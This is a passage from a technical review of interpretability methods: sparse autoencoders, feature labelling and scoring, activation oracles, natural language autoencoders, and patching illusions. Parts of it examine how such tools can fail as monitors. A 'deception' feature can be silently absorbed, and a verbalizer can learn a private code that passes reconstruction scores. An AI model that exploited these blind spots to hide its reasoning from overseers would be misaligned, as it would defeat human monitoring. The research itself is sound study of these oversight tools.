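| Direction B | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
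| Strengths of A and B on "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Strengths of A and B on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Loss on "short" with λ = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

An encoder can produce the strengths in the right-hand column by computing ReLU(h₁ − h₂) for A and ReLU(1.41h₂) for B. The absorbing dictionary has the lower loss, so training favours it. A cap on active features also favours it, because "short" needs one active feature instead of two. A researcher who examines feature A sees it respond to "sun", "sand" and "seven" and labels it "starts with S". That label is wrong for "short", even though direction A is exactly the network's direction for starting with S.

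Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause using four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, a setting without superposition. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2-2B. One feature at layer 3 classified words starting with "S" with an F1 score of 0.81 (a measure that combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected). It did not activate on "short", although the model could spell that word and a linear probe could detect its first letter. A different feature, which activated on variants of "short", had a direction only about a fifth as similar to the probe's as the main feature's was. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in the probe's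 direction.

Ablating the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using information about the first letter even though the feature that seemed to track it had zero activation.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds released by other people. This matters for anyone who monitors a model with a single feature. A feature labelled "deception" may be inactive because a more specific feature for one kind of deception has absorbed it, and looking at examples where the general feature is active would not reveal this.

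### Directions that match but never activate

Absorption separates two questions that recovery scores often merge: whether the dictionary contains a concept's direction, which depends on the decoder, and whether the corresponding feature activates when the concept is present, which depends on the encoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows that the answers can differ completely.

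The simplest case is the one-number layer from earlier, which stores h = f₁ − f₂. Suppose an SAE has a feature with direction 1 and strength ReLU(h). It is active when only f₁ is present (h = 1) and inactive when only f₂ is present (h = −1). The direction for f₂ is −1, which lies on the same line. Many recovery scores ignore signs, so they count the SAE's direction as a perfect match for both f₁ and f₂.

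Bal trained SAEs on a toy network that represented 22 features in 8 dimensions. In the better SAE, each of the 22 had a matching SAE feature whose dictionary direction had an unsigned cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. But two of the matching SAE features, with similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, were never active on 500 inputs containing only the network feature they matched. In both cases, two network features pointed in opposite directions along the same line, and unsigned similarity doesn't distinguish between opposite directions. For example, the SAE feature matched to network feature 8 was active on every input containing network feature 1.

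Bal could still use that direction to steer feature 8, although it was useless for monitoring the feature. Forcing the direction's strength to be negative, which the encoder never does by itself, raised the network's output for feature 8 about 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average.

The study's headline figure, that as many as 77% of recovered features were silent in a worse SAE, overstates the problem. It refers to 17 of 22 closest matches, of which only one met the 0.90 threshold. In a more carefully controlled rerun, 3 of the 18 recovered features were silent. The matching also keeps only the closest direction, so a slightly less similar one with the correct sign may have been active instead. Bal's test on GPT-2 is too small to show how common the problem is in real models, since only 7 of 83 concepts had an adequate match and 1 of those matches was silent. Checking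 whether a feature is ever active takes only one pass of the encoder over examples of the concept.

### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE found the network's own features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. They conclude that an SAE's features should be treated as a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

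Individual features vary widely around the average. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and checked how often each feature reappeared, with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more, in the other 95. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8%.

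Unstable features mattered less than stable ones to reconstruction and the model's predictions. Removing them made both only slightly worse, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Descriptions of unstable features tended to mention word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while stable features more often corresponded to phrases and broader meanings.

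Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, in which 80 features pointed in directions across the whole space and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run, because different runs divided the plane differently. This is the same problem as choosing axes for the plane that predicts refusal. In GPT-2, the region shared by the unstable features has far more dimensions than a plane. Its effective dimension is around 60% of that of the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

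Studies disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81% of features were stable in SAEs trained with the older L1 penalty on total activation strength, compared with 52% in TopK SAEs of similar sparsity. The L1 SAEs explained less variance, however (83% against 89%). Paulo and Belrose also found L1 SAEs more stable. Song and colleagues found the reverse on synthetic data, where average similarity to the true features was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for L1.

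Part of the explanation may be that the synthetic problem was small and used the correct k. The measures also differ. Song and colleagues pair up the features of two dictionaries and average the similarities of the pairs. TopK SAEs reached about 0.80 on a language model's activations, but that could be the average if half of the pairs matched perfectly and the other half had a similarity of only 0.6.

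In Mendelovici's terms, consistency is also a matter of reliability rather than validity. Absorption follows from the training loss, so it is likely to recur with every seed. A feature that appears in all 96 SAEs can therefore fail to fire on the same inputs where it should in all of them.

### The case for SAE features

The strongest evidence that SAEs find something about the network comes from combining these checks. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the large set of stable features, those that reappear across seeds, collapsed on a GPT-2 with random weights, although the features could still get good scores for their descriptions. Stability therefore helps distinguish the trained network from the random one in a way that description scores do not. The stable features in the trained model also account for most of the effect on its predictions. There is much better evidence that a feature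 belongs to the network when it is stable, absent from random networks and influential than when it merely has a convincing label.

Causal effects alone are weaker evidence, because they show only that a direction can be used to control the model. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, removing the SAE features that both a truth probe and the model relied on changed far more answers than removing random features, so such features can capture something specific. But with the frozen decoders, some edits using random directions also succeeded.

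Instability may be partly fixable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After brief training, this SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. Song and colleagues found that features with similar directions in different runs tended to have descriptions with similar meanings, so a researcher could carry interpretations over from one SAE to another.

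SAEs may also be useful even if their features aren't the network's own. Anthropic's researchers found a unit that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge without having to choose that concept in advance, as a probe would have required. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that a reusable vocabulary of features can support exploration beyond predefined tasks. Features used this way are leads for further tests, so a wrong one wastes time but doesn't necessarily produce a false conclusion.

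The advantage is smaller when people already know what they want to find or change. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for steering a model toward a particular language. Steering with a simple difference between average activations scored 84.5, and a version using SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap, but the result gives little reason to prefer the SAE for that task.

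### How far to trust SAE benchmarks

To compare SAE designs, researchers mostly use SAEBench, a collection of tests that includes sparse probing and causal editing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench by repeating tests on the same SAE, tracking scores during training, and comparing scores with the ground truth on synthetic data.

Two tests of SAE quality failed badly. One deletes features to remove a misleading correlation from a classifier, and the other checks whether deleting the features for one class leaves classifiers for other classes intact. With 500 features deleted, scores on both tests fell as the SAE was trained, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

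Other tests are usable but noisy. Chanin estimates that in standard one-feature sparse probing, the scores of two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 in the frozen-decoder comparison is smaller than that, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three training runs. The near-tie may therefore reflect the test's imprecision as much as the SAEs themselves. A newer version uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and can reliably detect a difference of only 0.004, so it would be a stricter test of frozen baselines.

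Even so, few tests can detect small improvements. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded the noise. Four of those seven measure reconstruction, which can be high even when the features are wrong. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed.

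Synthetic benchmarks don't need indirect measures because the true features are known. SynthSAEBench, which Chanin used for the comparison with the truth, generates activations from 16,384 known directions. Most of the features form hierarchies in which a child feature can be active only when its parent is, and this condition produces absorption. One score measures how closely the learned directions match the true ones. It ignores sign, so it could count the opposite directions in Bal's experiment as matches, but a second score measures whether each learned feature is active at the right times.

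When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on this benchmark, TopK again recovered features best. With 20 active features, the average similarity between a true direction and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. But on real activations, the frozen version of TopK was about as competitive as those of the other designs. A design's success on synthetic data may depend on how closely the data fit its assumptions.

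SynthSAEBench also assumes that activations are sums of a few directions, which is still a hypothesis for language models. It has no text or later layers, so Chanin could not use it to check feature descriptions or causal editing. A perfect score means that an SAE has recovered the directions that generated the activations. It does not show which directions later layers read, which was the open question in the example of the coloured shapes.

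## Does the description attached to a readout say what the activation contains?

Most people who use an SAE feature rely on its label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", so they need to know how well the label fits. Newer readouts have no separate labelling step. A language model takes in an activation and returns sentences about it, which, unlike a raw number, can be false without further interpretation.

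### How features get their labels

A person or a language model labels a feature by reading the passages that activate it most and proposing a description of what they have in common. OpenAI researchers automated this process in 2023 for neurons in GPT-2, and others later applied the method to SAE features, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) recount in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

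Another language model then scores the label by using it to predict the feature's activity on new text. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes three versions of this test. In simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. In detection, the scorer decides whether anything in a passage fits the label. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether those tokens fit the label. Detection and fuzzing are usually measured by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of active passages the scorer accepts and the share of inactive passages it rejects, so random guessing gives 0.5.

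The score depends heavily on which passages go into the test. Suppose a feature responds to all kinds of pets, but most strongly to dogs. Its 20 strongest passages all mention dogs, so it gets the label "dogs". On 1,000 new passages, the results are:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Passage mentions dogs | 40 | 10 |
| Passage doesn't mention dogs | 160 | 790 |

The feature is active on 80% of the passages that mention dogs, which is the label's precision. But only 40 of the 200 passages that activate the feature mention dogs, so the label's recall is 20% and its balanced accuracy is 0.59. If the test had used only the strongest active passages, all of them about dogs, balanced accuracy would have been 0.99. Someone who relied on that score and inferred from the feature's activity that a passage mentions dogs would be wrong four times out of five.

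Which passages activate a feature most strongly also depends on the collection of text searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the sentences that most activated the same neuron in different datasets. The sentences from one dataset often shared an obvious theme, but the theme changed from dataset to dataset. The neuron seemed to encode a simple concept because each dataset covered too narrow a range of English to show that it was responding to something more complicated. Similarly, someone who looked for the pet feature's strongest passages in reports from cat shows would have labelled it "cats".

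Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They took each label to claim that the neuron is active on all texts that fit the label and on no others, which requires both precision and recall. Even the best-scoring labels had high error rates, and when the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts in the labels. OpenAI's researchers had themselves warned that a predictive test can't distinguish what a neuron does from something correlated with it, as Šekrst and Geld point out.

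### What later scoring changed

Later tests use passages from the whole range of a feature's activation strengths. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labeller sees up to ten of the strongest passages and five from each quarter of the range. The test includes random inactive passages and harder ones on which a feature with a similar direction is active. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of the share of active passages that fit the label and the share of inactive ones that don't, so a high share can't make up for a very low one. By this formula, the label "dogs" would score 33 out of 100.

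*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) explains another approach, which is to write new text from the label and check whether it activates the feature. This tests precision but not recall. About 80% of new passages about dogs would activate the pet feature, so "dogs" would look like a good label.

A label can also be accurate without identifying its feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found a set of annotations in which 101 features share the label "plural nouns". It proposes discrimination scoring, which checks whether a label fits its own feature's passages better than those of the features with the most overlapping activity. A correction that needs less compute divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. That seems too harsh, because a label shared by 101 features can be true of all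 of them.

The way researchers construct test passages can make the scores hard to interpret. Chen examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels. Inactive passages had 3.6 marked tokens on average, compared with 1.9 in active ones. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the inactive passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969. Language models that read the label and the text reached 0.838. On 500 other features, a counting rule that wasn't given that number reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

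The language models didn't seem to be counting marks, so their scores may still have come from the labels. In a simulation test on passages cut at random points, the correlation was 0.33 using the real labels and 0.01 using shuffled ones, so the labels carry some information about when features are active. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 is weak evidence that a label is accurate if a rule that ignores the label can score higher. Chen doesn't find that published rankings of features are wrong.

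### Readouts that return sentences

An SAE label stays the same whenever its feature is active, whereas an activation oracle writes a new answer for each activation and question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to do this. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At an early layer, the researchers add the activation h to the oracle's own activation r at each placeholder:

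r′ = r + ‖r‖ × h/‖h‖.

Dividing by ‖h‖ removes the activation's length. The oracle therefore receives the same input for (3, 4) as for (6, 8), and its answer can depend only on direction.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about a model's instructions or yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In others, the oracles had to predict the words before or after the activation's position in the text. The oracles were tested on models that hint at a secret word but never state it. They named the word 21% of the time, versus 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

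Supervised training of this kind needs questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic avoid this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation ĥ. The verbalizer's training reward is essentially

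−‖h − ĥ‖²,

so it earns more for text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation more closely.

Without preparation, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on Claude's guesses about what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. During the later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style of those guesses. For three Claude models, the reconstructions eventually explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

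NLAs can reveal things that nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before the prompt gave any plausible reason to mention it. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples that paired an English translation of a prompt with a reply still in the original language.

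The descriptions also contain many errors. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage doesn't mention. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes held up 64% of the time, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens.

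### Useful descriptions with mostly unsupported claims

A description can be informative even if most of its claims are wrong. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. In one test, a language model answered questions about the source texts, such as their topic, sentiment or tense, using only the descriptions. In another, a language model split each description into individual claims and compared them with the source text.

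| Model under study | Questions answered correctly | Assertions unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description they take up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

In one example, the source gives a performer's stage name, Jonn Hart, and his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveys that the text is about someone's real name, but the names it gives, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, are all wrong. The two measures therefore don't conflict, because one correct cue may be enough to answer a question even when the description also contains invented details, each of which counts as another bad assertion.

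### Why the reward permits false claims

The reward compares two activations but doesn't measure whether the text between them is true. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction requires only that the text identify the activation, which it can do without describing it correctly.

A false claim in a description may not make the reconstruction worse, since the reconstructor can ignore it. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed individual claims in descriptions from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. The reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims, though this is a lower bound because the test can miss claims that matter. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, but hiding their content words ruined the reconstruction, which suggests that reconstruction depends on the gist. Dingeto also found that the activations contained few of the specific facts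 in the descriptions. The instructions for Claude's guesses had encouraged it to include specific examples from the text, which may have taught verbalizers to supply names and quotations whether or not the activation contains them.

A false claim can also help the reconstructor. Suppose the verbalizer writes "Rome" whenever an activation is about Paris, and "Paris" whenever it is about Rome. A reconstructor that has learned to swap them can recover the activation perfectly, but a person reading the description learns the wrong city. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves more generally that every reconstruction score stays the same if the verbalizer's words change meaning consistently and the reconstructor undoes the change. No such score can therefore guarantee that a human reader will learn the truth.

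In small artificial cases where Dingeto knew the correct content, standard training produced private codes like this in all five runs. There is less evidence of them in full-sized NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that translating descriptions into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, and Denamganaï found signs of a private convention in one of two NLAs. A more ordinary possibility is that false claims help reconstruction when they are close to the truth. Naming the wrong king from the right dynasty still directs the reconstructor towards Korean history, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing false but relevant claims harmed reconstruction more than removing unrelated ones.

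Zhang and Turner tested how much an NLA depends on true descriptions by having Claude write deliberately false ones for the first stage of training. After the full training, this NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, although a judge found 99.3% of its claims implausible. Claude's false descriptions had usually still quoted the last word of each text correctly. An NLA first trained on only the final paragraph of Claude's normal descriptions, which is about the last token, explained 67%, so a small part of the description may account for most of the explained variance.

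More training on reconstruction doesn't reliably make the descriptions more accurate. In the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. Lek and colleagues also found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, while in Anthropic's NLAs the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

The reward can also fail to credit true information. If activations have length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve with a given text is

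2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of the activations that produce that text. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A text that correctly narrows these down to the first two leaves μ at zero and the error at 2, the same as no text at all.

Lek and colleagues therefore gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewarded text that helped it remove the noise. In the example, ruling out the two vertical directions now makes the task easier. The change lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted assertions from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, instead used a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Fifty extra training steps with this reward made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but using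 it throughout training made them vague and hedged.

### Absent from the text but present in the activation

A claim with no support in the source text can still be true of the activation, because a network computes things that its input doesn't contain. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude Opus 4.6 is writing a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description mentions a rabbit, which the model then uses as the rhyme in the next line. A judge who saw only the text so far would mark "rabbit" as unsupported, along with the claims about Russian.

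A claim that the source text contradicts could still be correct, if the model misread the text and the description accurately reports the mistake. Lek and colleagues state that they measure whether the source supports a claim, not how well a description captures the model's internal computation. Zhang and Turner call claims "implausible" instead of "false" for the same reason.

This probably doesn't account for most of the unsupported claims. There is no obvious reason for a model that has just read Di'Jonn Grizzell's real name to represent him as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Claims such as "the model suspects that this is a test" are harder to judge because the source can neither support nor contradict them. Among the claims that people can check, themes are much more reliable than details, but it's unclear whether a claim about a model's suspicions is more like a theme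 or a detail.

Training that rewards descriptions for agreeing with the source text would discourage mention of anything the network inferred for itself. Bazzani and Mossing reduce this risk by penalising only claims that are verifiably false.

### The activation or the describer's own knowledge

Even when a description is true, little of it may also come from the activation. If an activation suggests Paris, the language model writing the description can add the Seine from its own knowledge. A probe that encodes the rules of Othello raises the same problem.

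In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the original text without any activations. On common tests that ask for facts about the text, it did as well as or better than methods that describe activations. A high score on these tests therefore doesn't show that such a method has learned anything about the network beyond its input. Li and colleagues also suggest reconstructing the input from the activation and having a model answer from the reconstructed text. If its answers are about as good as the method's, the method may only be recovering the input and answering from it.

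Stronger tests check whether descriptions include information that isn't in the text, such as the secret words. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations arithmetically, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". When the activations came from the words themselves, the descriptions named the target, here "queen", 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. For analogies in which the third word's activation alone never produced the target, 77% to 82% of descriptions of the combined activation still named it. The descriptions therefore depend at least partly on the activation.

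NLAs can also reveal information that a model can't easily report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the document. The activations may contain these facts, but the verbalizer could also have learned to infer them from other clues. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate when it read the documents directly, so an auditor with a stronger model may not need the NLA for such questions.

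An auditor often needs to distinguish a true account from a similar false one. Denamganaï tested this with short accounts of conversations and versions with one or two claims changed. On a scale where 0 is the result with shuffled evidence and 100 is perfect, a language model that read the NLA descriptions scored 12 for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 for Gemma-3-12B. When it read the conversations themselves, it scored between 92 and 100. For Qwen, replacing the NLA's description with an activation oracle's answer raised the score to 19.

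The conversation doesn't always show what influenced the model's answer. In another experiment, Denamganaï determined whether a hint in the prompt had caused the answer by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. An auditor who concluded from this that the hint had played no role would have been wrong.

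### Confidence in an oracle's answer

An oracle usually gives an answer whether or not the activation supports one, so a reader needs to know how likely the answer is to be right. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways to obtain a confidence score for four oracles, using models with secret words. The oracles' accuracy ranged from 17% to 65%.

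Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful information. One oracle answered 100% both when it correctly named the secret word "blue" and when its answer was wrong. Asking the same question 20 times was more informative, because the most common answer made up 75% of the samples in the first case and 10% in the second. For free-text answers, this agreement rate gave the best-calibrated confidence, and five known secret words were enough to tune the randomness of the sampling.

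Agreement can mislead outside the task on which researchers calibrated it, because an oracle can make the same mistake every time. The wording of the question can also affect the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings changed their own oracles' scores by up to 10%. They also point out that asking whether a model represents its user as Russian suggests an answer, which the oracle could repeat without reading it from the activation. An NLA receives no question that could suggest an answer.

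If an auditor can list all the possible answers, Torrielli and colleagues recommend forced choice, which compares the probabilities the oracle gives to each one. On some oracles this more than doubled accuracy, and it was the best method for separating right answers from wrong ones. But the right answer has to be on the list. Suppose the oracle gives "moon" a probability of 0.04 and the other 19 words 0.01 in total. Forced choice then returns "moon" with 80% confidence, even if the secret word is not on the list.

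## Do interventions settle whether a readout is correct?

To test whether a network uses what a readout identifies, researchers usually change the activation and see whether the output changes. This gives them evidence that observation alone can't provide. But an edit can change the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use, or leave it unchanged because another pathway compensates.

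### What observation leaves open

Suppose a layer's activations have two entries, x₁ and x₂, and every input a researcher tries produces an activation of the form (t, 0). The later layers might compute x₁ or x₁ + 5x₂. Both functions return t on every observed activation, so no probe, correlation or comparison of averages can distinguish them. If the researcher adds 1 to x₂, the output stays the same if the later layers compute x₁ and rises by 5 if they compute x₁ + 5x₂.

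Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. Let F be the function that the later layers compute, let V be the space spanned by the differences between observed activations, and let h₀ be one of those activations. For any direction ζ perpendicular to V, the function

F_ζ(h) = F(h) + ζ·(h − h₀)

agrees with F on everything observed. But if an edit adds u to the activation, its effects under the two functions differ by ζ·u. Unless u lies inside V, some choice of ζ makes this difference any number one likes, so the observations determine neither the size of the effect nor its sign. The proof assumes that nothing else known about F rules out such additions.

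In their experiments, the typical steering edit lay almost entirely outside V, partly because they compared so few prompts at a time. A group of 11 prompts spans at most 10 of the thousands of dimensions in activation space.

Anyone with the network's weights can learn more than observation alone reveals by computing the gradient, which shows how F responds in directions that no input has explored. Guo and colleagues estimate an edit's effect by multiplying the edit by the gradient, entry by entry, then adding up the products and averaging over prompts. They compare this estimate with the effect that a linear probe implies. Suppose the two entries of an activation are always equal and the later layers use only the second. A probe fitted to the first entry would imply that adding 1 to it raises the output by 1, because the two rise together in the observed data. But the gradient for the first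 entry is 0, which correctly predicts that changing that entry alone has no effect.

The difference is large in language models. Guo and colleagues ablated single SAE features in GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming the language of a country. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probes did so in 17% to 35%. A prediction of zero counted as a miss, and the probes, which read only the final token, predicted no change for any feature that was never active there. Their low scores therefore don't by themselves show that probes usually predict the wrong sign.

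In one example, which was chosen after the results were seen, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that an observational method ranked first barely changed the probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient came close to predicting both results.

Gradients describe small changes, so they can poorly predict the effects of large ones. When Guo and colleagues steered with a feature at the highest strength they had observed for it, the gradient still gave the right sign almost every time. At five times that strength, the real effect usually differed from the estimate by more than 50%. Finding out what a large edit does requires running the network with that edit, and the result still needs interpreting.

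### A patch that creates its own pathway

Patching usually replaces a whole activation, but researchers can also patch along a single direction v of length 1. They keep the rest of the activation h and replace only its position along v with that of a source activation:

h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h) v.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can mislead, using a network that returns its input. The network turns a number x into the activation (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and then outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is zero for every input, so only h₃ carries x to the output. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run on 5.

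| Direction patched | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The mixed direction in the last row works as well as the real one. Its h₁ part differs between the two inputs, which gives the patch a difference to copy, and its h₂ part can change the output. Patching either part alone has no effect. Someone who looked only at the outputs would conclude that the mixed direction carries x through the network.

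Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence about Mary and John going to a store stops at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model answers "Mary". Earlier research had traced this partly to a signal about which of the two names comes first, and had found that the MLP at layer 8, a part of the layer that processes each token separately, contributed little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless applied distributed alignment search to that MLP, as well as to the residual stream after layer 8. This method trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They then measured how much each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one in the model's output. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name is ahead on average.

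| What they patched | Reduction in the lead | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its inert part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

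The inert part of a direction is the part that has no effect on later computation. The MLP's 3,072 numbers reach the rest of the network only through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the rest of the network. No direction in the residual stream is completely inert, so for the residual-stream direction, Makelov and colleagues removed the part that has no effect on the three attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) most important for this task. Removing these parts eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but left most of the residual-stream direction's effect intact. Makelov and colleagues could also find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is poor evidence of anything the MLP learned.

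The same mechanism may explain why editing a fact works even at layers where other tests suggest the fact isn't stored. For example, researchers can make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" by changing one MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues found that, in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a popular editing method is close to an intervention along one direction. When they removed that direction's inert part, the intervention did almost nothing to make the new answer more likely. The edit changes the model's answer, but its success doesn't show where the model stored the original fact.

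### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search. They point out that the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which they would have read as a failure to find anything. When they repeated the experiment, they got 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. They also criticise the measure based on the lead, because a patch that lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the lead without changing the answer.

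Makelov and colleagues defended the graded measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that removes half of the lead matters even if it takes two or three of them to change the answer. This seems right, but it means the illusion is more likely to mislead people who use the graded measure, since the stricter measure gave the MLP direction a very low score.

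Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the inert part is a bad test, because it rejects the direction that carries x in the toy network. Removing the inert part of (0, 0, 1) leaves the remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But that calculation uses the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the remainder's line, which amounts to rescaling the remainder to length 1, and the output is then 5. The mixed direction passes too, because the toy network has only one output and all remainders therefore lie on the same line. This means the test can't distinguish a good direction from a bad one in the toy network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

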